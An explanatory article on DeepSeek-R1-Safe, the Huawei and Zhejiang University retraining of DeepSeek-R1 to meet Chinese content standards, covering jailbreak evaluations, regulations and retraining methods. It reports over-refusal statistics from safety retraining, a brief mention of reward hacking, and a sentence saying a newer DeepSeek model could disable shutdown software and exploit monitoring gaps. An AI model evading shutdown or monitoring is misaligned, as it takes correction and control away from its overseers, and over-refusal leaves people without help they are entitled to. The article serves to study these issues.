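# DeepSeek-R1-Safe: the 2025 retraining of DeepSeek-R1 by Huawei and Zhejiang University to meet Chinese content rules

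## What DeepSeek-R1-Safe is and who made it

DeepSeek-R1-Safe is a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained to meet China's content rules. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, announced the model on 18 September 2025. The partners took R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released in January of that year, trained it further on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and put the result online for anyone to download. Huawei says the retrained model blocks nearly 100% of plainly worded harmful requests, including politically sensitive ones, and that the retraining reduced R1's performance by less than 1%.

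Reuters said the success rate was for "preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics". It also quoted Huawei's broader phrase, "common harmful issues", which includes political content, toxic speech and incitement to illegal activities. The model is therefore both a familiar kind of safety retraining and a case of state-mandated alignment, which means training a model to follow limits on content or values that a government has set.

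### DeepSeek-R1 and how DeepSeek trained it

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights (the 671 billion numerical parameters set during training), run them on their own machines and train them further. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, which allows modification and commercial use without further permission from the company. The release drew attention well beyond the field because R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests at what seemed a fraction of the cost. A selloff of Western AI stocks followed.

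R1 is also a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a chain of thought in which it works through the problem, tries approaches and corrects its mistakes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on the model, that this text ran to more than 18,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the hardest competition problems. The chain of thought complicates safety work because harmful material can appear in it even when the final answer is harmless.

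A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. All later training is called post-training, which changes how the model behaves and costs far less. DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for post-training R1 and a forerunner, R1-Zero, cost about $294,000 in total, excluding the base model. The two main post-training methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example prompts paired with the answers it should give, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

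For R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question and compared them with one another. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the 16 rewards spread. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. In mathematics and programming the reward came from fixed rules, such as whether the final number was right or whether the code passed its tests. No rule of that sort can decide whether an answer is harmless. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate model to do the scoring, on 106,000 prompts with responses that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe".

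Such scores played a small part in R1's reinforcement learning. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the model-based scores for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. It had found that longer training on these scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring without getting better at the task.

### How safe R1 was as released

Safety training of this sort aims largely to teach a model to refuse to answer forbidden requests. The trained model may still answer some of them, or it may refuse acceptable requests too, which is called over-refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a forbidden request, for example as role-play, so that the model answers it.

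Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. They used a later version of GPT-4o to classify each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. In a second round, they randomly paired the questions with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232. The table shows their results for R1 and some of its contemporaries, as percentages of replies.

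| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refusal, plain question | Refusal, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
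| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

On plain questions, R1 did a little worse than GPT-4o. Under jailbreaks, it did far worse than any other model in the table, and worse than DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model without R1's reasoning training. The comparison with the American models is not quite fair to R1, because their figures include the effect of any external filters their makers run, while the first row is for R1 without filters.

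The second row shows R1 as DeepSeek serves it to the public. Software checks each user's message against a list of keywords and passes suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards, one of which requires replies to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. If V3 finds a breach, the service can withdraw the reply. The filter cut the rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly by refusing. So the public service's safety depended largely on separate software that people who downloaded the weights did not get.

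An outside test made R1's weakness widely known in early 2025. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreaking program against R1. The program found a working jailbreak for each of the 50, at a total cost of under $50. Later accounts often overstate this result by saying that R1 answered every harmful prompt, as *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does in its abstract. Cisco's 100% is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 85.9%, because DeepSeek applied ready-made templates at random instead of searching for a jailbreak that worked. Both figures measure R1's responses to jailbreaks. When harmful questions were put plainly, R1 answered about a quarter of them unsafely, by DeepSeek's count.

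Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Its test could not confirm or rule this out, because it compared finished models without varying their training. The gap between R1 and V3 in DeepSeek's own figures is better evidence that something in R1's post-training made it easier to jailbreak, though it does not show which step caused this.

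### Why R1 invited a retraining

Both tests concerned harms that most countries would recognise, such as cybercrime and violence. Chinese regulators also require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, Reuters noted, and companies across Chinese industry had by then adopted or adapted R1. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications operator, had already tested R1 against a Chinese government standard in February 2025. Their study, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), found shortcomings in both R1 and V3.

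DeepSeek advised developers who run R1 on their own servers to build a filter like its own. Huawei and Zhejiang University instead changed the model's weights, so that every copy would carry the refusals. The MIT licence allows this, but it also allows anyone to train the model to refuse less. Guo and colleagues warned that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its safety protections.

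DeepSeek's own policy now distinguishes between a model and the service around it. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk-management framework that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). According to Liu's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek acknowledges that the guardrails on its servers are not included with the weights, and it will test each open-weight model without them before release. The tests will cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but political content is not a separate category.

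### The announcement and the release

Huawei presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai, and described it in a post on the messaging service WeChat late on Thursday 18 September 2025. The model had been trained on a thousand of Huawei's existing AI chips. The same day, after years of secrecy about its chipmaking, the company published plans for its future AI chips.

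The most detailed English account of the launch ceremony is The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, though it deserves some caution because, according to a note at the end, generative AI helped draft it. By this account, Ren Kui, dean of Zhejiang University's College of Computer Science and Technology, explained the training method, including the purpose-built collection of safety examples, the retraining, and the underlying hardware and software. Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend computing business, also attended, as did Chen Chun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who presented the model as a benchmark for trustworthy AI.

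Zhejiang University and Huawei describe the project in Chinese in its code repository's README file, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe Framework"). According to this file, Huawei worked with the university's School of Cyberspace Security, and the released model is the full-size R1 after safety training. The file outlines four steps: generating training data, supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and evaluation.

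DeepSeek does not appear to have been involved in making DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which is named after the model it derives from. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University, but Reuters found no sign that he or his company took part. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, listed five places where the partners had posted the model: GitHub, GitCode, Gitee, ModelZoo and ModelScope. The first three are code-sharing sites, and GitCode and Gitee are Chinese. ModelZoo is Huawei's collection of models for Ascend chips, and its copy of the project holds the README and a script for running the model. The weights are on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing AI models.

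Little seems to have happened to the model since. The only later change in the ModelZoo file list, made about three months after the upload, updates the documentation to point to GitCode instead of Gitee. Neither Huawei nor the university appears to have announced a successor or named an organisation that uses the model. DeepSeek has released newer models with different safety problems. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group tested the latest of them and found stronger controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

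### Two confusions of name

Huawei and Zhejiang University's model shares the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe with one that China Unicom released in March 2025, six months before Huawei's announcement. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom measured R1's weaknesses in Chinese, then retrained R1 and the six smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They added "-Safe" to the name of each retrained version, so the 671-billion-parameter model became DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei and Zhejiang University's model is the same size, and a search for one easily turns up the other. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the account that published the files. China Unicom's are on GitHub under UnicomAI, while an account named ZJUAISafety, after the usual abbreviation for Zhejiang University, submitted the other model's files to ModelZoo.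 From here on, DeepSeek-R1-Safe means the model from Huawei and Zhejiang University.

The other confusion is about the chips. Jackson wrote that Huawei had used its "Ascend 1000 accelerator chips", which makes 1000 look like a product number. Huawei used 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Reuters, which was reporting from Huawei's post. The Chinese term is 千卡集群, a "thousand-card cluster", where a card is a circuit board carrying an AI chip. 千卡 is also the everyday Chinese word for kilocalorie, which is why the same article says Huawei trained the model on a "1,000-calorie cluster". The AI Track's reference to a "trillion-parameter model" may be a similar slip. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Chinese writers describe models of that size as 千亿, "hundred billion", which is easy to mistake for a trillion.

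## The Chinese rules on what a public AI model may say

In China, a 2023 regulation and its supporting technical standards determine what counts as a "safe" chatbot. The regulation sets general duties, which the standards turn into test questions and pass marks.

### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023. The regulation took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic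 hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Further clauses deal with discrimination, business ethics, personal rights and accuracy.

The Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Huawei and Zhejiang University could therefore retrain R1 in the laboratory without coming under the Measures, but a company that runs a public chatbot on the retrained model must comply. The Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it.

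Article 17 also requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. This description is broad enough to fit almost any public chatbot. If a provider finds illegal content in its service's output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, report the matter and correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, which the article calls "model optimization training". Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

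### From duties to standards

The Measures do not define how much forbidden content is too much. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, gave the first detailed answer in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) sets out how providers should test a service and what to put in the assessment report they submit when filing. A provider may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. If it builds on another company's model, that model must already be on file with the regulator. TC260 also required providers to assess their chip supply chain, especially whether supply would continue. This gives providers a reason to prefer Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

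On 25 April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on TC260-003, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November, about six weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1-Safe, so TC260-003 was the document in use while Huawei and Zhejiang University trained the model. The change made little difference to their target, because both documents contain the same 31 risks and the same pass marks, and the final text of the new standard had been online since 30 June.

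The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignores it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted how far anyone could enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

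### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard groups the risks under five headings, which closely follow the five clauses of Article 4 in the Interim Measures.

| Heading | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; anything else that laws and regulations prohibit |
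| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
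| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user |

The first three risks are the plainly political ones. Their wording is broad, and the standard does not explain what harms "the national image". Each provider has to write its own procedure for recognising every risk in an answer. "False and harmful information" and the clause on other prohibited content can also cover political statements.

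### The question banks and pass marks

Under Appendix B, a provider writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out the 31 risks, with at least 50 on each risk under the first two headings and at least 20 on each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

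Testers then draw questions at random. For the main test they calculate the qualified rate, the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. They do this once by hand and once with keyword lists or classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories). The table gives the pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025, including those for training data.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
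|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
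| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Providers must also reject any data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks.

The two refusal tests apply a rule from section 5.2, which says that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others. For example, a model would have to refuse to write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system but answer a question about how the National People's Congress works. The provider decides which question bank less obvious cases go into.

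Suppose a hypothetical model A gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 main questions when people check them and 940 when software does. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%), so it passes. A more cautious model B gives acceptable answers to 990 of the main questions on both checks and refuses all 300 questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%). The limit is 15, so model B fails even though it produces much less forbidden content than model A.

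Without this limit on over-refusal, a developer could meet the other two marks by teaching a model to decline anything about Chinese politics or history. The limit means the model has to discuss at least some of these subjects, and its answers to the main test still have to avoid harming the national image. The rules therefore push developers to teach acceptable answers as well as refusals.

The refusal test is also a stricter check on political content than the 90% mark. The three plainly political risks might account for only 150 of the 2,000 questions in a minimum-size question bank, or about 75 in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed only those 75 would have a qualified rate of 92.5% and pass. In a minimum-size bank of questions to refuse, the same risks make up at least 60 of the 500 questions, or about 36 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 36 would refuse no more than 88%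 of the sample and fail.

The tests have weaknesses. Providers write the questions, and under TC260-003 they may also mark the answers. Chance also affects the results, since a model that refuses 6% of acceptable questions overall would still pass a test of 300 random ones more than a quarter of the time. Neither document requires the question banks to include jailbreaks. GB/T 45654-2025 does require providers to monitor user input for adversarial attacks, but it sets no score for how well the model resists them. A model could therefore pass every test in the table and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, R1's greatest weakness.

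### Why a filter is not enough

Section 5.2 applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which a note in the standard defines as original content that comes directly from the model without further processing. A filter that withdraws a bad answer acts after the model has produced it, so it cannot raise the score. To raise the score, the developer has to change the model's output by changing its weights.

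In DeepSeek's test with plain questions, 74.8% of R1's replies were free of unsafe content without the filter and 91.5% with it. If the pass mark had been 90%, R1 would have passed only with the filter. DeepSeek used its own questions and categories of harm, so these results do not show how R1 would score on the Chinese tests.

The standard also suggests that developers fine-tune the model on examples that people have labelled for safety, with a reviewer approving each one. For problems that appear once a service is running, it mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used these two methods to post-train R1, and Huawei and Zhejiang University used them again to retrain it. Providers still need filters, because section 6.5 requires them to screen users' messages and act against people who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

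The standard does not mention reasoning text, but its definition of raw output appears to include a reasoning model's chain of thought, since the model writes that text directly. If it does, a model that worked through forbidden material in its reasoning would fail a test question even if its final answer was harmless.

### Who wrote the standard

The organisations behind DeepSeek-R1-Safe helped to write the test. The preface to GB/T 45654-2025 lists some forty drafting organisations, including Zhejiang University (third on the list), Huawei's cloud-computing company, Huawei Cloud, and DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not among the drafters of the 2024 document, TC260-003. China Unicom, whose researchers made the other model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, helped to draft that document.

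Both documents also list individual drafters, including Ren Kui and Qin Zhan, without giving affiliations. Ren Kui is the name of the Zhejiang University dean who explained the model's training at its launch. The partners' membership in the drafting group is not unusual, as the list also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. But as members, they probably knew the requirements well before the standard took effect.

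### What "safety" means in these rules

The Chinese titles of both documents use the word *anquan* (安全), and Mandarin generally uses this one word for both "safety" and "security" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The drafters' English title for the standard is "Basic security requirements", but the Georgetown translators chose "safety" in most places because they thought the text mainly concerned accidents and unforeseen problems. The same word appears in the Chinese term for national security, so a Chinese developer can call a model "safe" partly because it will not encourage separatism and still be using the word in its ordinary sense.

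English-speaking AI researchers more often use "safety" for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, which have a smaller place in the Chinese tests. In 2024 TC260 told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these dangers. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage, and these dangers are not explicitly listed among its 31 risks, though a provider could count some of them under terrorism, national security or other illegal content.

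DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is much closer to the second meaning, as its four areas of risk run from cyberattacks to loss of control. Liu reported that DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers in each area:

- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights after the usual safety evaluation.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed models. They need further analysis, protective measures and approval from an internal ethics committee of at least seven people.
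- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only with documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

A model passes or fails the standard based on what its answers contain, while DeepSeek's tiers depend on what the model is capable of. A weak model that freely criticised the government could be L1 and fail the standard. A model able to plan a serious cyberattack could be L3 and pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The tiers are company policy, and the state's rules still apply to DeepSeek's public services.

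### The rules in late 2026 and a US comparison

The Interim Measures are still in force more than three years after they took effect. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 apps and functions had gone through a simpler registration with local offices, for products that call a model already on file. Apps must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number.

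China still had no general AI law as it entered 2026 (MoFo Tech, *AI Trends For 2026*), but it has continued to add narrower rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists several. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January, with a provision on AI and a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for serious violations. In April the regulator had local authorities penalise popular apps that failed to label AI-generated content. A new version of the government's AI safety framework followed in September and covers AI agents and weaknesses in open-source models.

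Rules for AI companions, which imitate human personalities, have applied since 15 July. Mayer Brown (2026) explained that an earlier draft of them extended the approach in the 2025 standard by requiring providers to train on data that conformed to state-mandated values, not just filter outputs. Publishing weights remains legal. Webster argued in August that fear of dissidents was unlikely to change this, because the state monitors the domestic internet closely and Chinese models already have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights".

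The United States has also set rules on the political content of AI, but they apply to what the government buys. Under the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* of 23 July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into their outputs. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which is critical of the order. Vendors must provide documents such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) or test results, but not the weights. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust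 in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies guidance on applying the order, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Hickok (2026) criticised this guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models, a weakness that the Chinese system shares. The Chinese rules apply much more widely, covering every generative AI service open to the public in mainland China, whereas an American company can ignore the order if it does not sell to federal agencies.

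## How the model was retrained, and whether such training can be undone

The README for DeepSeek-R1-Safe explains the purpose of each of the project's four stages but gives no formulas or settings. But the general methods are well known, and two other groups that retrained R1 or smaller related models published more about their data and results.

### The four stages

The first stage produced a corpus of training text in Chinese and English. Zhejiang University and Huawei based it on Chinese and foreign law and on "core values", presumably the Core Socialist Values that the Interim Measures require. The examples contain a safety chain of thought as well as a safe reply, so they show the model how to reason about a risky question before answering it.

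The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, which starts from R1's existing weights and the new examples. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the standard method adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\ln\frac{1}{q_1} + \ln\frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{1}{q_T}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct token at position $i$, given the prompt and the earlier part of the response. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Training therefore most affects the parts of the safe response that R1 was least likely to write. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on retraining newer DeepSeek models on Ascend chips, uses an equivalent formula. After this stage, the model tends to imitate the examples, including on similar questions that were not among them.

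For the third stage, Zhejiang University and Huawei name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among their methods. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and score new answers. The fine-tuned model then writes answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

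The first term is the average score $r$ of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and the developer sets the strength of the penalty with $\beta$. Without the penalty, the model could lose other abilities or drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

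The optimal solution to this objective, which real training only approximates, gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a question has only two answers, an acceptable one that scores 1 and an unacceptable one that scores 0, and the starting model gives the acceptable one 25% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ its share rises to 71%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ to 98%. A weaker penalty makes the acceptable answer more likely, but the probability of the unacceptable one never reaches zero.

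The fourth stage tested both safety and general performance. Zhejiang University and Huawei describe the corpus as suitable for both training and testing. The README does not say whether they kept the test questions out of the training data, and any overlap would make the model look safer than it is.

### An invented example

For example, in the first stage the developers might write the question "Should Taiwan become independent?" in Chinese and English and add a chain of thought that identifies a risk of encouraging separatism. The reply might then give the official position that Taiwan is part of China, or it might be a refusal. The README does not explain which questions in the corpus are paired with answers and which with refusals.

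Fine-tuning makes that reasoning and reply more likely, token by token. For the third stage, we assume that the partners used DeepSeek's scoring method, which compares several answers to one question, and that the model writes four answers. We made up the rewards below and calculated the advantages from them with DeepSeek's formula.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for independence | 0 | −1.39 |
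| Declines to discuss the subject | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Gives the official position after weighing the case for independence in its reasoning | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Gives the official position without weighing that case | 1 | +1.39 |

Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. With these rewards, the model learns to repeat the official position more often than to refuse, and to leave the opposing case out of its reasoning. If the refusal had scored 1 and the last answer 0.4, the model would have learned mainly to refuse. In the fourth stage, evaluators might reword the question, then hide it in a role-play, and give the model mathematics problems to check whether it had lost any ability.

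### What the README leaves out

The README does not cover several choices that would have shaped the model's behaviour:

- how many examples the corpus contains, and how many of them are political
- whether people, R1 or another model wrote the reasoning and replies
- whether the corpus includes harmless questions, to guard against over-refusal
- who or what scored the answers in the third stage, and by what criteria
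- how long each training stage lasted, and how strong the drift penalty was

The project's file list includes no training code or corpus. The README lists the required version of several pieces of Ascend software only as "in development" (在研版本). Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training or tell which stage produced a particular behaviour.

The size of the corpus would not reveal much by itself. *SLAI T-Rex* describes fine-tuning a DeepSeek model to turn planning problems, such as scheduling, into mathematics and code. When the researchers increased the number of examples from 10,000 to 50,000, the model's score on one test fell from 62.7% to 58.7%. They suspected that the larger set contained more poor examples, and got better results by correcting the smaller one.

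### China Unicom's retraining

China Unicom produced the other model named DeepSeek-R1-Safe in March 2025, using only supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues combined safety examples with ordinary reasoning examples because they expected safety data alone to harm the models' reasoning. They updated all the weights of the full-size R1 and its six distilled versions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with the same five headings as the national standard. One part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content. The other uses risky questions to measure how often the model refuses, replies responsibly with positive guidance, or replies harmfully. The table gives percentages. They published averages for all seven models and for the six smaller ones, from which the figures for the full-size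 R1 can be calculated.

| Measure | Seven models, before | Seven models, after | Full-size R1, before | Full-size R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 73.6 | 84.4 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Refusals | 60.5 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 81.0 |
| Responsible replies | 53.0 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 78.8 |
| Harmful replies | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The paper's text gives the average rise in refusals as 18.39 percentage points, but its figures give 8.39. The full-size model improved most at recognising content that incites separatism, where its accuracy rose by 72 points from no more than 28%. A fairly small set of examples was therefore enough to teach R1 to recognise a political category it had mostly missed, although choosing the right option in a test is easier than writing an acceptable answer.

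The retraining did little harm to reasoning. The full-size model lost 1.8 points on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. All seven models got worse at programming, by between 0.3 and 4.1 points, while the distilled models' results in mathematics ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. Huawei's claim of a loss below 1% is plausible given these figures, but the size of the loss clearly depends on the test. China Unicom's tests did not measure over-refusal, because all the refusal questions were risky.

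### RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University and three partner institutions, also retrained R1. They did measure over-refusal, and found a good deal of it. In their paper, *RealSafe-R1*, they noted that R1 often pointed out the danger of a request in its reasoning and then complied anyway. They concluded that it could already recognise many risks and mainly needed to learn how to respond to them.

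The researchers had R1 write the training data, expecting examples in its own style to do less damage to its reasoning than the short refusals in older safety datasets. They gave it harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse whenever it identified a clear risk in its reasoning, and discarded any response without an explicit refusal. This left 15,000 examples, 10,000 for plain requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They had earlier tried giving R1 detailed safety policies, but this worked less well because R1 sometimes placed a harmful request in a more lenient category when reasoning.

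They fine-tuned five distilled models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but not the full-size R1. The table shows results for two of them, in percent. The first two rows come from XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that look similar.

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe questions fully refused | 35.5 | 98.0 | 26.5 | 81.0 |
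| Safe questions fully answered | 90.0 | 9.6 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 62.2 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 47.9 | 49.3 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 34.3 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 |

Resistance to jailbreaks also improved. The 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score under an automated jailbreaking method fell from 0.73 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the most harmful. Its reasoning scores hardly changed, and the drop in competition mathematics was about one problem in a set of 30.

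Retraining cut the share of safe questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered from nine in ten to one in ten. Even the largest model refused 18.8% of safe questions outright, up from 4.8%. The Chinese standard allows 5%, though its questions are probably easier because they need not look dangerous. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe the rise in refusals as slight, which does not fit the results for the smaller models. The likely cause of the rise is that every prompt in the training data was one the model should refuse.

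Mathematics and programming tests cannot detect over-refusal, because they contain no questions that a model would be likely to refuse. A developer could therefore truthfully report almost no loss of performance for a model that had become much less useful. Over-refusal was generally milder in the larger RealSafe models, which is encouraging for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1-Safe, but the content of its training corpus probably matters more than its size.

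### Training on Ascend chips

The cluster of about 1,000 Ascend chips ran MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's software for training language models on its chips. Running the finished model takes at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up more than 1.3 terabytes, so few people who download the model can run it.

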